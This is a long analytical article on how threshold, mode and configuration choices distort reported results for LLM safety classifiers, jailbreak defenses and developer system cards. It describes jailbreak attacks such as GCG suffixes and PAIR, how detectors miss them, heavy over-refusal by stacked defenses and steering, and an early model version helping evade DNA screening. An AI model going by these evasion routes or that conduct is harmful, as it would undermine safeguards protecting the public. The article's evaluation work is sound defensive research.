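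### When a new threshold helps

Other safety classifiers can also have different false-positive rates on different benchmarks when the threshold stays fixed. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, asked seven models that accept images and text whether inputs were unsafe. They set thresholds to give 5% false positives on the training part of one benchmark. On that benchmark's test part, three ways of scoring gave average false-positive rates of 5.4% to 6.0%. On a second benchmark, the same thresholds gave rates of 16.2% to 17.4%.

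Adjusting the scores to match how often inputs were actually unsafe in the first benchmark didn't solve the problem. The false-positive rates on the second benchmark were still 17.4% and 19.5%. For one scoring method, detection rose from 29.7% on the first benchmark to 40.7% on the second, but the classifier also flagged nearly three times as many safe inputs. Someone who saw only the detection rates might conclude that it transferred well.

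An operator can correct this kind of drift by collecting harmless messages from the new source and resetting the threshold. The detector's usefulness then depends on how well it ranks attacks above harmless messages. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) separate threshold drift from poor ranking in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. They trained linear probes on one image-and-text safety benchmark and tested them on another, in both directions.

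The original thresholds, set for 5% false positives, flagged 1.7% to 13.6% of safe inputs in one direction and 55.0% to 79.5% in the other. New thresholds brought every false positive rate to between 4.2% and 5.1%. This was almost guaranteed, because the researchers measured the rates on the same safe inputs they had used to set the thresholds. The probes then caught only 6.4% to 14.4% of unsafe inputs on average, compared with the 5% that flagging inputs at random at a 5% rate would catch.

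To check whether a better threshold existed, Zhang and colleagues chose one using the test labels. Even with this oracle threshold, the transferred probes caught only 6.9% to 14.8% of unsafe inputs, while probes trained on the second benchmark caught 34.4% to 88.9%. The transferred probes had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.67, so they ranked unsafe inputs little better than chance. An oracle threshold would be misleading as a headline result, but it is a useful diagnostic here because if the best possible threshold still fails, the problem is in the scores.

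The jailbreak detector HiddenDetect has an AUROC of 0.09 for SAA on Llama-3, so it nearly always rates an SAA prompt as less suspicious than a harmless one. No usable threshold would catch these prompts. MTK's failure on Llama-2 is less severe. It rates SAA prompts as more suspicious than most harmless messages, so a slightly looser threshold would catch them, but that threshold would also flag more harmless messages across all traffic.

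### One threshold for sixteen datasets

Goehausen and Sousa, who criticize per-dataset thresholds, show how much worse their own detector, Gate, performs with a single threshold. They report *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and the true-positive rate, which is high only if both are high. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those that flag at most 1% of harmless prompts across all the datasets together, then applied it to each of the 16 datasets.

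Across all 12,111 prompts, Gate catches 95.4% of attacks at this threshold and has an F1 of 97.4%. F1 varies widely by dataset. It is 99.7% on one set of attempts to extract a system prompt, 80.2% on BIPIA (attacks hidden in documents and other outside content), and 74.6% on ILION-Bench (role-playing prompts).

Choosing a separate threshold for each dataset raises the two low scores considerably. On ILION-Bench, F1 rises to 83.6% if Gate is allowed to flag 7.9% of harmless prompts. On BIPIA, it rises 11.7 points to 91.9% without Gate flagging any harmless prompts, so the shared threshold was stricter than that dataset needed. BIPIA has only 125 prompts, so some of that improvement could be luck.

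Goehausen and Sousa also propose a measure of how well a threshold transfers across datasets. For each dataset, they find the threshold that would give the target false-positive rate on that dataset alone, then subtract the shared threshold. The spread is the standard deviation of these differences. A small spread means one threshold suits all the datasets, while a large one means some get far more or fewer false positives than intended. The spread is useful to report, although it can't cover datasets that contain only attacks. The preprint charts it but doesn't give the number.

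The preprint does give numbers for a related check. In five rounds of training and testing, the thresholds with the best F1 were 0.65, 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.55. The preprint calls this "tight clustering", which is hard to accept when the values cover almost half the scale. F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%, so it barely depends on the threshold here. The false-positive rate depends on the threshold much more. Moving from 0.5 to the stricter headline threshold lowers F1 by only 1.3 points but cuts the false-positive rate from 4.2% to 1.0%.

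The comparisons with competitors are less strict than the headline result because they re-tune Gate's threshold on the test data, which the preprint calls "double-dipping". The column that compares Gate with its best competitor also favors Gate because, according to a note to the results table, it shows a matched result only if the new threshold improves Gate's score. The column for Lakera Guard, a commercial competitor, doesn't use this rule, and on two datasets Gate scores lower there than at the shared threshold.

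The preprint also gives two accounts of where the headline threshold came from. One passage describes a search over the same predictions that produce the headline results, and another describes using separate validation data. The difference probably matters little with one threshold and 12,111 prompts, but a reader can't tell whether the headline results have the same problem reported for the preprint's comparisons.

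### Thresholds chosen on the test data

An oracle threshold inflates a score more when the test is small. *GuardNet* (2026) compares successive versions of a jailbreak detector by their highest F1 across many thresholds on a private benchmark of 50 prompts. The paper discloses that this benchmark partly overlaps with information used in development. On 200 prompts from a different benchmark, the detector's F1 was 0.714, about 0.206 below its validation score. Some of that drop must come from the change of data, so it doesn't measure the effect of the threshold alone.

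The effect of choosing a threshold on the test data can be negligible when the test is larger and there is only one number to choose. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) built a guard that decides whether an AI agent should carry out an action, ask the user first or refuse. One threshold controls the choice between acting and asking. For their main results they used 0.68, the value with the fewest errors on 1,436 test actions. When they chose the threshold on separate development data instead, they got 0.65 and comparable results.

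The best threshold varied with the service the agent was using. It was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Chen and colleagues recommend setting it separately for each service, which an operator can do because the service is known before the agent uses it.

Not tuning the threshold at all can also be unfair. Many evaluations use a threshold of 0.5 for every guard model, but the models' probability scores aren't directly comparable. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guards on prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Two specialized guards, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their highest F1 at a threshold of about 0.1 and scored considerably lower at 0.5. Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model used as a guard, scored about the same at any threshold and tended to flag too much.

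A default threshold can also make a guard look better than it is. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares guards at thresholds that flag no more than 5% of safe items. Some guards exceed that limit at their default settings, and their detection can fall sharply when their thresholds are adjusted to meet it. A fair comparison therefore uses the same rule to set a separate threshold for each guard, then keeps it fixed across all the attacks and languages the guard is supposed to handle.

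Tasawong and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold in their main results by using the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. This prevents an arbitrary default from determining how the guards compare. But like AUROC, it doesn't show whether a guard that ranks prompts well in both English and Burmese needs a different threshold for each language.

### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

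Per-condition tuning can be a problem even if nobody adjusts a numerical threshold. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, labels messages as safe, controversial or unsafe. An operator who needs a yes-or-no decision has to choose between strict mode, which treats controversial messages as unsafe, and loose mode, which treats them as safe.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists scores for both modes on every benchmark, but according to the captions, each average uses the better mode for each benchmark. The tables underline the scores chosen. The reported average is therefore at least as high as either mode's own average, which readers can calculate from the individual scores. These are the F1 scores for the largest model, with eight billion parameters, beside the highest average of any other developer's guard in the same table.

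| Benchmarks | Printed average | Strict mode | Loose mode | Best other guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 68.4 |
| English responses | 83.9 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 79.9 |
| Chinese responses | 87.1 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 63.0 |

On English prompts, the tuning gap of 3.7 points changes the ranking. Qwen3Guard's reported average is 3 points above that of PolyGuard, a competing guard, but either mode alone averages slightly less than PolyGuard. The two smaller models also beat PolyGuard's 87.0 with their reported averages of 88.1 and 89.3, but their best single modes average 84.7 and 86.2. In the other three rows, Qwen3Guard leads in either mode. On a multilingual benchmark of harmful prompts, strict mode scores higher in every language, so there is no gap.

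The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains the two modes by noting that benchmarks follow different policies about what counts as harmful. On Aegis, which has a strict policy, the largest model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which is more permissive, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. An operator knows its own policy and can choose the matching mode before any message arrives.

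This is a fair defense of having two modes and of reporting each on the benchmarks that match its policy, but it is a weaker defense of the average. A company with a single policy will run one mode, and its users' messages won't come sorted by benchmark. The average could represent a group of operators who each choose the right mode for their own policy, but then the competing guards, which have one setting each in these tables, should also have their thresholds tuned for each benchmark.

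Choosing the better mode for each benchmark also affects the evidence that the "controversial" label helps. In one experiment, the Qwen Team trained a four-billion-parameter model with and without the label. On the English prompts, the version without it averages 85.8. The version with it averages 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode, and 89.4 when the better mode is chosen for each benchmark. The label makes the guard adjustable, which may be useful, but in this test neither mode alone averages higher than the version without the label.

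Other developers have reported the two modes differently. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives each mode its own row and average. In one comparison across languages, the eight-billion-parameter model scores 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode, and each score describes a system that someone could run. *Iris Content Guard* turns both modes into continuous scores and gives each a threshold that flags at most 5% of safe items. At those thresholds, strict mode catches 43.2% of harmful requests and 66.3% of harmful responses, while loose mode catches 47.1% and 64.9%. Most of the difference between the modes disappears when both are held to the same false-positive limit.

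## Can one setting refuse every kind of harmful request and still answer harmless ones?

A single setting usually can't refuse every kind of harmful request and still answer nearly all harmless ones. With one filter at one threshold, a chatbot answered 0.4% of the harmful prompts from one collection and 7.5% of those from another, and refused 10.8% of harmless prompts. With seven defenses running together, another chatbot resisted 98% of attacks but refused 83% of harmless prompts. In both tests the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, so the chatbots would probably refuse harmless prompts less often in ordinary use. Most researchers who published such results kept one setting throughout, so their tables show the trade-off directly. The main exception is SmoothLLM, whose headline chart shows the best of 30 settings.

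### Random changes and a vote

SmoothLLM adapts randomized smoothing to text. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that some jailbreaks stop working after a few random typing changes. Their defense has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Change q% of the characters in each copy at random. The changes can be insertions, swaps or one continuous patch of new characters.
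3. Send every copy to the chatbot and use an automatic judge to label each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. Return an answer that agrees with the majority.

The operator has to choose q, N and the type of change. More copies help only if the changes usually break the attack. If 80% of altered copies fail to produce a harmful answer, a vote over ten copies blocks the attack 99% of the time. If only 40% fail, the vote blocks the attack 37% of the time with ten copies and 24% with 20. A higher q breaks more attacks but also garbles harmless questions.

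The setting in the headline chart varies by attack and model. For each pairing, Robey and colleagues tried five values of q, from 2% to 20%, and six values of N, from 5 to 10, and plotted the combination that gave the best results. They disclose this in an appendix but don't list the winning combinations in the passages describing the choice. They suggest that an operator could search for the best combination in practice because the defense runs quickly, but the operator would have to use one combination for all attacks.

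They also report results at one fixed setting, with ten copies and 5% of characters changed. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, before and after adding the defense. GCG attacks add a suffix that is usually gibberish, while PAIR attacks use ordinary language.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 58 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 34 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 23.8 → 0.8 |
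| PAIR | 82 → 47 | 4 → 1 | 76 → 12 | 50 → 25 | 53.0 → 21.3 |

This setting stops nearly all GCG attacks but leaves PAIR with 40% of its original success. On GPT-3.5, it reduces PAIR's success by a factor of about six, compared with a factor of 29 in the headline chart. The choice of setting may explain only part of that difference, since the two tests may have used different attack prompts and judges.

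Swaps stop more attacks than patches but do more damage to the model's usefulness. GCG succeeded against Llama-2 3.1% of the time with swaps and 11.0% with patches when the defense used two copies and changed 10% of characters. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, Llama-2 scored 76.7% without the defense. With ten copies and 5% of characters changed, it scored 67.0% with patches and 62.1% with swaps. Guessing would score 50%, so swaps removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

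Robey and colleagues describe the scores with and without the defense as particularly close on OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question. But at the same setting with swaps, Llama-2's score fell from 33.8% to 23.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Their main example of the loss of usefulness uses patches and 20 copies, while their claim of less than 1% attack success uses swaps, so combining the two would mix metrics from different settings.

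One variant of the defense can return the answer to the unaltered prompt. In tests, it followed instructions as well as the undefended model and resisted attacks about as well as the standard version. But the published rule returns that answer when the vote is for no jailbreak, which would let an attack through whenever its altered copies failed to jailbreak the model. The published condition is probably reversed.

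Later researchers have often run SmoothLLM at one setting when comparing it with their own defenses. *AlignTree* (2025) uses 10 copies and 10% swaps. *Attention Slipping* (2025) tries three swap percentages, then uses 20 copies and 12.5% swaps for all four models.

The defense's effect at a fixed setting also depends on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used four copies and 10% swaps. On Vicuna, the defense cut the success rate of a fixed suffix attack from 32% to 5%, but that of fluent attacks adapted to the defense only from 74% to 65%. Robey and colleagues had found no advantage in adapting the attack, but they adapted only GCG.

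### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), looks for a harmful request hidden by extra text. It removes some of a prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs a safety filter on what remains. It repeats this for many possible removals and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

If an attacker adds up to d tokens to a harmful request, and the defense tries every relevant way of removing up to d tokens, one of the shortened versions must be the original request. If the filter recognizes that request as harmful, the defense is guaranteed to block the prompt, whatever tokens were added.

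The guarantee depends on using a mode that matches where the attacker added the text. Suffix mode removes tokens only from the end, insertion mode removes one continuous block from anywhere, and infusion mode removes any combination of tokens. The table shows how many shortened versions the filter must check when d is 6.

| Mode | 20-token prompt | 40-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 6 | 6 |
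| Insertion | 105 | 225 |
| Infusion | 60,459 | 4,598,478 |

Infusion mode covers everything that the other two modes cover for the same d, so an operator could in principle always use it, but it slows down quickly as the number of tokens grows. With DistilBERT, a small and fast filter, it took an average of 0.32 seconds per harmless prompt for up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. Insertion mode handled up to 30 tokens in 0.30 seconds.

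An operator who chose infusion mode with six tokens would therefore lose the guarantee against a 20-token suffix, a length that GCG attacks have used. Insertion mode with 30 tokens is a better single choice for known attacks, since it covers both suffixes and single blocks. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that required infusion mode. In insertion mode, the DistilBERT version correctly classified 118 of 120 harmless prompts (98.3%).

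The headline result uses one setting throughout, with Llama-2 as the filter in suffix mode and up to 20 tokens. In that setting, the defense is guaranteed to detect 92% of harmful prompts and correctly clears 97% of harmless ones. The 92% is the filter's accuracy on harmful prompts with nothing added, so it would be the same in any mode. Accuracy on harmless prompts depends on the mode, because checking more versions of a prompt gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. With Llama-2, this accuracy fell faster in insertion mode than in suffix mode as the token limit d increased.

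The guarantee covers added text but not rewording. It may also be weaker for other kinds of harmful request, because the harmful prompts all came from AdvBench, a collection of blunt requests for harmful content. DistilBERT recognized all 120 harmful test prompts, but Kumar and colleagues had trained and validated it on the other 400 AdvBench prompts.

They also offer a faster version, GreedyEC, that has no mode to choose. In each round, it removes the token whose absence most raises the filter's harmfulness score for the rest of the prompt. With nine rounds, it caught over 94% of GCG prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens and flagged fewer than 4% of harmless prompts. It has no guarantee, and these attack results cover only suffixes.

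### Steering a model towards refusal

*Activation steering* changes the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a prompt (its activations). Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, describe the usual method. The developer averages the activations for prompts that the model refuses, subtracts the average for prompts that it answers, and uses the difference as a "refusal direction", r. While the model runs, the defense adds a multiple of r to its activations, h:

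h′ = h + λr

The setting is the strength, λ. The defense adds the same amount for every prompt, so it also pushes the model towards refusing harmless requests.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They calculated 11 refusal directions from different kinds of prompt, including hate speech, requests for professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. They then tested each direction on the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The results are averages over the 11 directions for Gemma, a model with nine billion parameters.

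| Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 23% |
| 30 | 96% | 55% |
| 60 | 99% | 86% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% |

Raising the strength from 10 to 100 increases refusals of harmful requests by about 5 percentage points and over-refusal by 74. The figures for strength 10 need some caution. Joad and colleagues selected the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. Weak steering towards refusal therefore appears to have cut over-refusal from 50% to 23%, which is hard to explain.

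At the same strength, some directions make the model refuse many more harmless prompts than others. At strength 30, the directions from incomplete questions and from requests the model can't carry out made it refuse 38% of harmless prompts, while the one from professional advice made it refuse 82%. Refusals of harmful prompts varied much less, from 91% to 99%. At high strengths, nearly every direction made the model refuse almost everything. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control over how often the model refuses and differ mainly in how the model words its refusals. Using a separate direction for each category of request would therefore probably not avoid the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

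The paper's main table uses one steering strength per model for all 11 directions. For Gemma that strength is 100, at which the model refuses almost everything. The stated rule was to use the smallest strength that reached 90% refusal while keeping over-refusal below a limit, but a strength of 10 reached 90% with ten of the directions. If anything, the table makes steering look less useful than it could be.

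*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds that steering generally makes models refuse prompts they would otherwise accept. The effect was strongest in Llama models and weaker in Qwen and Gemma, so a steering strength chosen for one model may not suit another.

Researchers have tried to reduce the side effect by steering only some requests or by making the push depend on the prompt. Sheng and colleagues take the second approach by replacing r with Δh, where Δ is a matrix learned from examples:

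h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues restrict Δ so that Δh is close to zero for a sample of harmless prompts, then fit it so that Δh is close to r for harmful ones. The same matrix Δ and strength λ apply to every prompt. If the fit is good, a higher λ produces more refusals of harmful requests and barely affects harmless ones. They report that this method largely preserved the model's general abilities while increasing refusals across several jailbreaks.

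The method depends on how well the sample represents harmless requests. It could still push a harmless request with unusual activations towards refusal. It would barely push an attack whose activations are combinations of those in the harmless sample, and raising the strength wouldn't help.

### One filter on two collections of harmful prompts

Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, answers a developer's question with a probability. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used it to judge whether prompts were harmful before passing them to a small Qwen chatbot. They tested it on 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench and on 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. The harmless prompts often contained alarming words.

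They compared an input filter, which blocks any prompt scoring at or above a threshold, with a tiered version. The tiered version blocks high-scoring prompts and passes low-scoring ones. The chatbot also answers prompts in between, but Jev checks the answer before the user sees it. The table gives percentages. The AdvBench figures in the "retuned" rows follow from the other columns.

| Configuration | AdvBench answered | XSTest harmful answered | All harmful answered | XSTest harmless refused |
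|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 67.1 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 1.2 |
| Input filter at 0.50 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| Input filter retuned to 0.765 | 0.8 | 14.5 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Tiered, 0.30 and 0.90 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Tiered, retuned to 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.6 | 12.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Raising the input filter's threshold from 0.50 to 0.765 hardly changes the results on AdvBench but nearly doubles the share of harmful XSTest prompts that the chatbot answers. Jev gives AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98, so almost any threshold blocks them. Harmful XSTest prompts average 0.87 and harmless ones 0.14. A developer who tested only on AdvBench might conclude that a lenient threshold is almost as safe as a strict one.

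Combining the two collections hides some of this difference, because AdvBench supplies 72% of the harmful prompts. With the original tiered settings, the chatbot answered 5.6% of all harmful prompts, but weighting the two collections equally would raise that figure to about 9.5%.

The headline results use the same thresholds for all three sets of prompts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari disclose that they chose the retuned thresholds on the same prompts they used for scoring. In a separate test, they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, allowing refusal of at most 10% of the harmless ones, and scored them on the rest. Both designs refused 14 of the 100 harmless test prompts. That is four more than the 10% limit would allow, but with so few prompts the difference could be chance. The tiered version had no advantage in this test.

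The blocked harmless prompts include "What is suicide?", which scored 0.59, and a question about choking an opponent in judo, which scored 0.88. The tiered version answered the question about suicide but still blocked the answer about judo. Overall, its check on answers stopped seven responses to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones.

A prompt counts as "answered" if the user received a response that the researchers' keyword search did not flag as a refusal. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered chatbot's answers to harmful prompts and found harmful content in 34, so the true rates of harmful answers are probably somewhat lower than the table suggests.

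### Running several defenses together

An operator might try to avoid choosing a single setting by running several defenses that catch different attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with seven defenses at fixed settings. Four had thresholds set to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions: a filter for improbable text, a filter for unusual tokens, and two probes that read the chatbot's activations, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer. The other three were a guard model, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a vote like SmoothLLM's.

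The table gives results in percent for Vicuna and the five defenses that block prompts outright. The last two columns count refusals by either the defense or the chatbot. "Matched" prompts are harmless counterparts of the harmful ones, and OR-Bench is a separate test of over-refusal.

| Defense | Fluent attacks blocked | Suffix attacks blocked | Plain harmful prompts blocked | Matched harmless refused | OR-Bench refused |
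|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter | 0 | 100 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Unusual-token filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Middle-layer probe | 0 | 22 | 89 | 26 | 25 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 0 | 21 | 15 | 17 |
| Guard model | 96 | 98 | 98 | 26 | 35 |
| No defense | – | – | – | 8 | 16 |

The guard model is close to the best defense against each of the three attacks, so the tuning gap is only 0.7 points. Without the guard model, the best results for each attack would average 63%, while the best single defense, the middle-layer probe, averages 37%.

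Combining all seven defenses added little protection beyond the guard model alone. Adaptive attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against the combination and 3.0% against the guard model, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the combination refused 83% of the matched harmless prompts and 99.5% of the OR-Bench prompts, compared with 26% and 35% for the guard model. The other six defenses together let 57% of attacks succeed, compared with 65% for the best of them alone.

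The full stack also refused harmless prompts that no single defense did. When the seven defenses were tested one at a time, 60% of the matched prompts were refused at least once. The full stack refused all of these and another 23%. The sum of the separate false-positive rates is an upper limit on the stack's rate if the defenses only block prompts, but not if some of them change how the chatbot responds. The system prompt and the vote in this stack both do that, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

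Stacking defenses therefore doesn't remove the need to choose settings. Alotaibi and Ahmed had to choose four thresholds, a system prompt, the settings for the vote and the order of the stack. The thresholds also didn't carry over well to other prompts. The middle-layer probe's threshold was meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts and 15% of an over-refusal set. Over-refusal also depended heavily on the kind of harmless prompt. With the system prompt that encourages refusal, Vicuna refused 39% of the matched prompts and 86% of the OR-Bench prompts.

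The headline results use these same settings for every attack, but they still depend on the choice of attack. When a language model rewrote the harmful requests, the success rate against the guard model rose from 3% to 19%, even though this attack used only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts.

None of 300 attacks succeeded against the full stack on Llama-2, which refuses more readily than Vicuna. The stack also refused every harmless prompt in both collections. Without the stack, Llama-2 refused 50% of the matched prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts.

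## Do red-teaming reports and system cards test one configuration?

Developers' safety reports usually cover several configurations of the same product. Developers often test refusals without the filters that protect the public version, and they test dangerous capabilities with few or no safeguards. They may also change the filters after publishing the report. They have good reasons for this, but a reader who combines figures from different tables may describe a product that doesn't exist. Comparisons between models can also depend on the configuration. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra caused harm about a fifth as often as the previous model, but over a third as often when both had the instructions that users get by default.

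Results also depend on the attacker's settings. In one experiment, the best single version of a jailbreak method succeeded on 69% of prompts, while three versions together succeeded on 88%.

### What can differ between two tables

A *system card* is a safety report that a developer publishes about a model, usually when releasing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers refusals, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health advice, factual errors and the model's behavior as an agent. At least five parts of the configuration can change between such tests: the version of the model, its instructions, how long it reasons, the filters around it and the number of attempts an attacker gets.

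Developers often update a model without changing its name. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Its *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for later updates, including October 2026 updates to two smaller GPT-6 models.

The instructions can also differ. OpenAI left out the standard developer prompt, which all of its own products include, when it tested how often Astra misleads users about its work. That prompt is meant to prevent such behavior, so the test measures the model's own tendencies and probably overstates how often users are misled.

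Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. Several of OpenAI's results are for maximum effort, which many users won't choose. More effort isn't always better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 first gave "max effort" as Fable 5's best setting on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Two days later, Anthropic corrected this to "high effort". A table that used the best effort level for each test would be an upper envelope.

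### The configuration behind each figure

OpenAI ran its refusal and jailbreak tests on Astra without its production safeguards, such as classifiers that check messages, to make sure the model's own behavior was safe enough. It notes that these safeguards make jailbreaks much harder.

One OpenAI chart plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones, so it covers both harmful compliance and over-refusal. OpenAI's general note on these tests implies that both measurements come from the model without outside safeguards. The chart therefore shows a real trade-off, but not the one users face, since production filters could change both results. Combining over-refusal from this chart with jailbreak resistance from a test with the filters on would mix two configurations.

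The table shows the configuration behind some of the published figures. The last two rows are from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment of a later OpenAI model.

| Test | Result | Configuration | What users get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: tries to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 0% of runs | Outside safeguards off | No |
| GPT-6 Astra: prompt injection, OpenAI's attacks | 0.21% of queries | Safeguards not stated | Not stated |
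| GPT-6 Astra: prompt injection, Gray Swan's attacks | 8.5% within 15 attempts | "Safeguards-enabled checkpoint" | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra: harmful outcomes in office tasks | 3.4% | No confirmation policy | No |
| GPT-6 Astra: harmful outcomes in office tasks | 3.0% | With confirmation policy | Yes, for the instructions |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: refuses to help evade DNA screening | 2.1% | Early version, biology filters off | No |
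| GPT-6.2 Astra: refuses to help evade DNA screening | 100% | Production safeguards on | Yes, as planned for launch |

The two prompt-injection results, 0.21% and 8.5%, differ partly because the attacker had more attempts in the second. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of working and all attempts were independent, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time. The rest of the difference must come from something else, such as the attacks themselves. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools and operate computers. A summary that quoted only one of the two figures would be misleading about the risk.

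The office tests gave the model ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, then checked for harm such as unauthorized purchases or leaked data. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user before acting. Without the policy, harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, to 3.4% with Astra. With the policy, which users get by default, they fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. The policy helped the older model much more, so the test without it makes the improvement look larger than it would be for users.

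There is almost no tuning gap in these office results. Using the policy for all seven kinds of harm gives Astra an average of 1.50%, and choosing the better setup for each kind would lower it to 1.43%. Readers can check this because OpenAI gives the full results for both setups.

Even the released product may have more than one configuration. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also has stricter rules for users under 18, which it tested with the under-18 protections on.

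### Tests with the safeguards off

A test of dangerous capabilities is meant to find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed. If the model refuses the questions, the test can't measure this, so evaluators often ask for a version with fewer safeguards.

SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra built on the same underlying model. One of its tests measures whether an agent can get dangerous sequences past the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. A version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, while the versions with production safeguards refused every request. The first result measures the model's capability, and the second measures how well the safeguards block this particular task. Reporting both is reasonable as long as each is labeled and nobody treats them as competing scores for one system.

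Capability scores can also leave out refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a set of difficult virology questions, but that score counts only the questions it answered. SecureBio explains that such scores don't measure how much help users can get when production safeguards are in place.

Anthropic gives different names to configurations of the same model. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes them as "two configurations" of one model.

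Anthropic's biology trials for the 5.2 release used Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that 13 of 16 participants in one scenario thought they couldn't have finished the task within 16 hours without it. Using Mythos makes sense for measuring danger, but the result doesn't show how much help Fable would give the public. Similarly, a refusal test on Mythos wouldn't show which harmful requests Fable's extra safeguards block, or which harmless ones they block by mistake.

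Google similarly limits access to its Flash Cyber model to vetted defenders, according to Futurum Group's analyst report *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers. For all three developers, "safeguards on" and "safeguards off" can therefore both describe something that real customers use.

### Changes between testing and release

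SecureBio, which received access on October 26, 2026, documented a large difference between an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra and the one planned for release. With the outside biology filters off, the model refused only 2.1% of the DNA-screening requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same kind of test. In some cases, it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion, using methods that could also work on a dangerous sequence.

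SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the filters off, and released the model on November 17. The versions with production safeguards had refused every request, so the gap mattered mainly for people who could get past the filters or had permission to use the model without them.

The updated version's 100% is probably good news, but it is weaker evidence than 100% on the first test would have been, because OpenAI knew which task had exposed the problem before it supplied the fix. Other biological tasks would better test whether the fix works generally. A report that gave only the final result would describe the release candidate correctly but omit that the fix followed an earlier test.

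In June 2026, two days after publishing the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected which configuration some results belonged to, changing "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also updated its description of the safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models. According to Anthropic, a request that triggers the new safeguard goes to an Opus model, another Claude model. Fable's test results therefore don't describe the answers to those requests.

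Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic changed the safeguards in August to reduce false positives. The change cut blocks by about 85% but still barred work that could be used for harm in areas such as virology and toxicology. Over-refusal figures from June would therefore make the August product look stricter than it was. Harmful compliance would also need to be retested, since a filter that blocks far fewer requests may let more harmful ones through.

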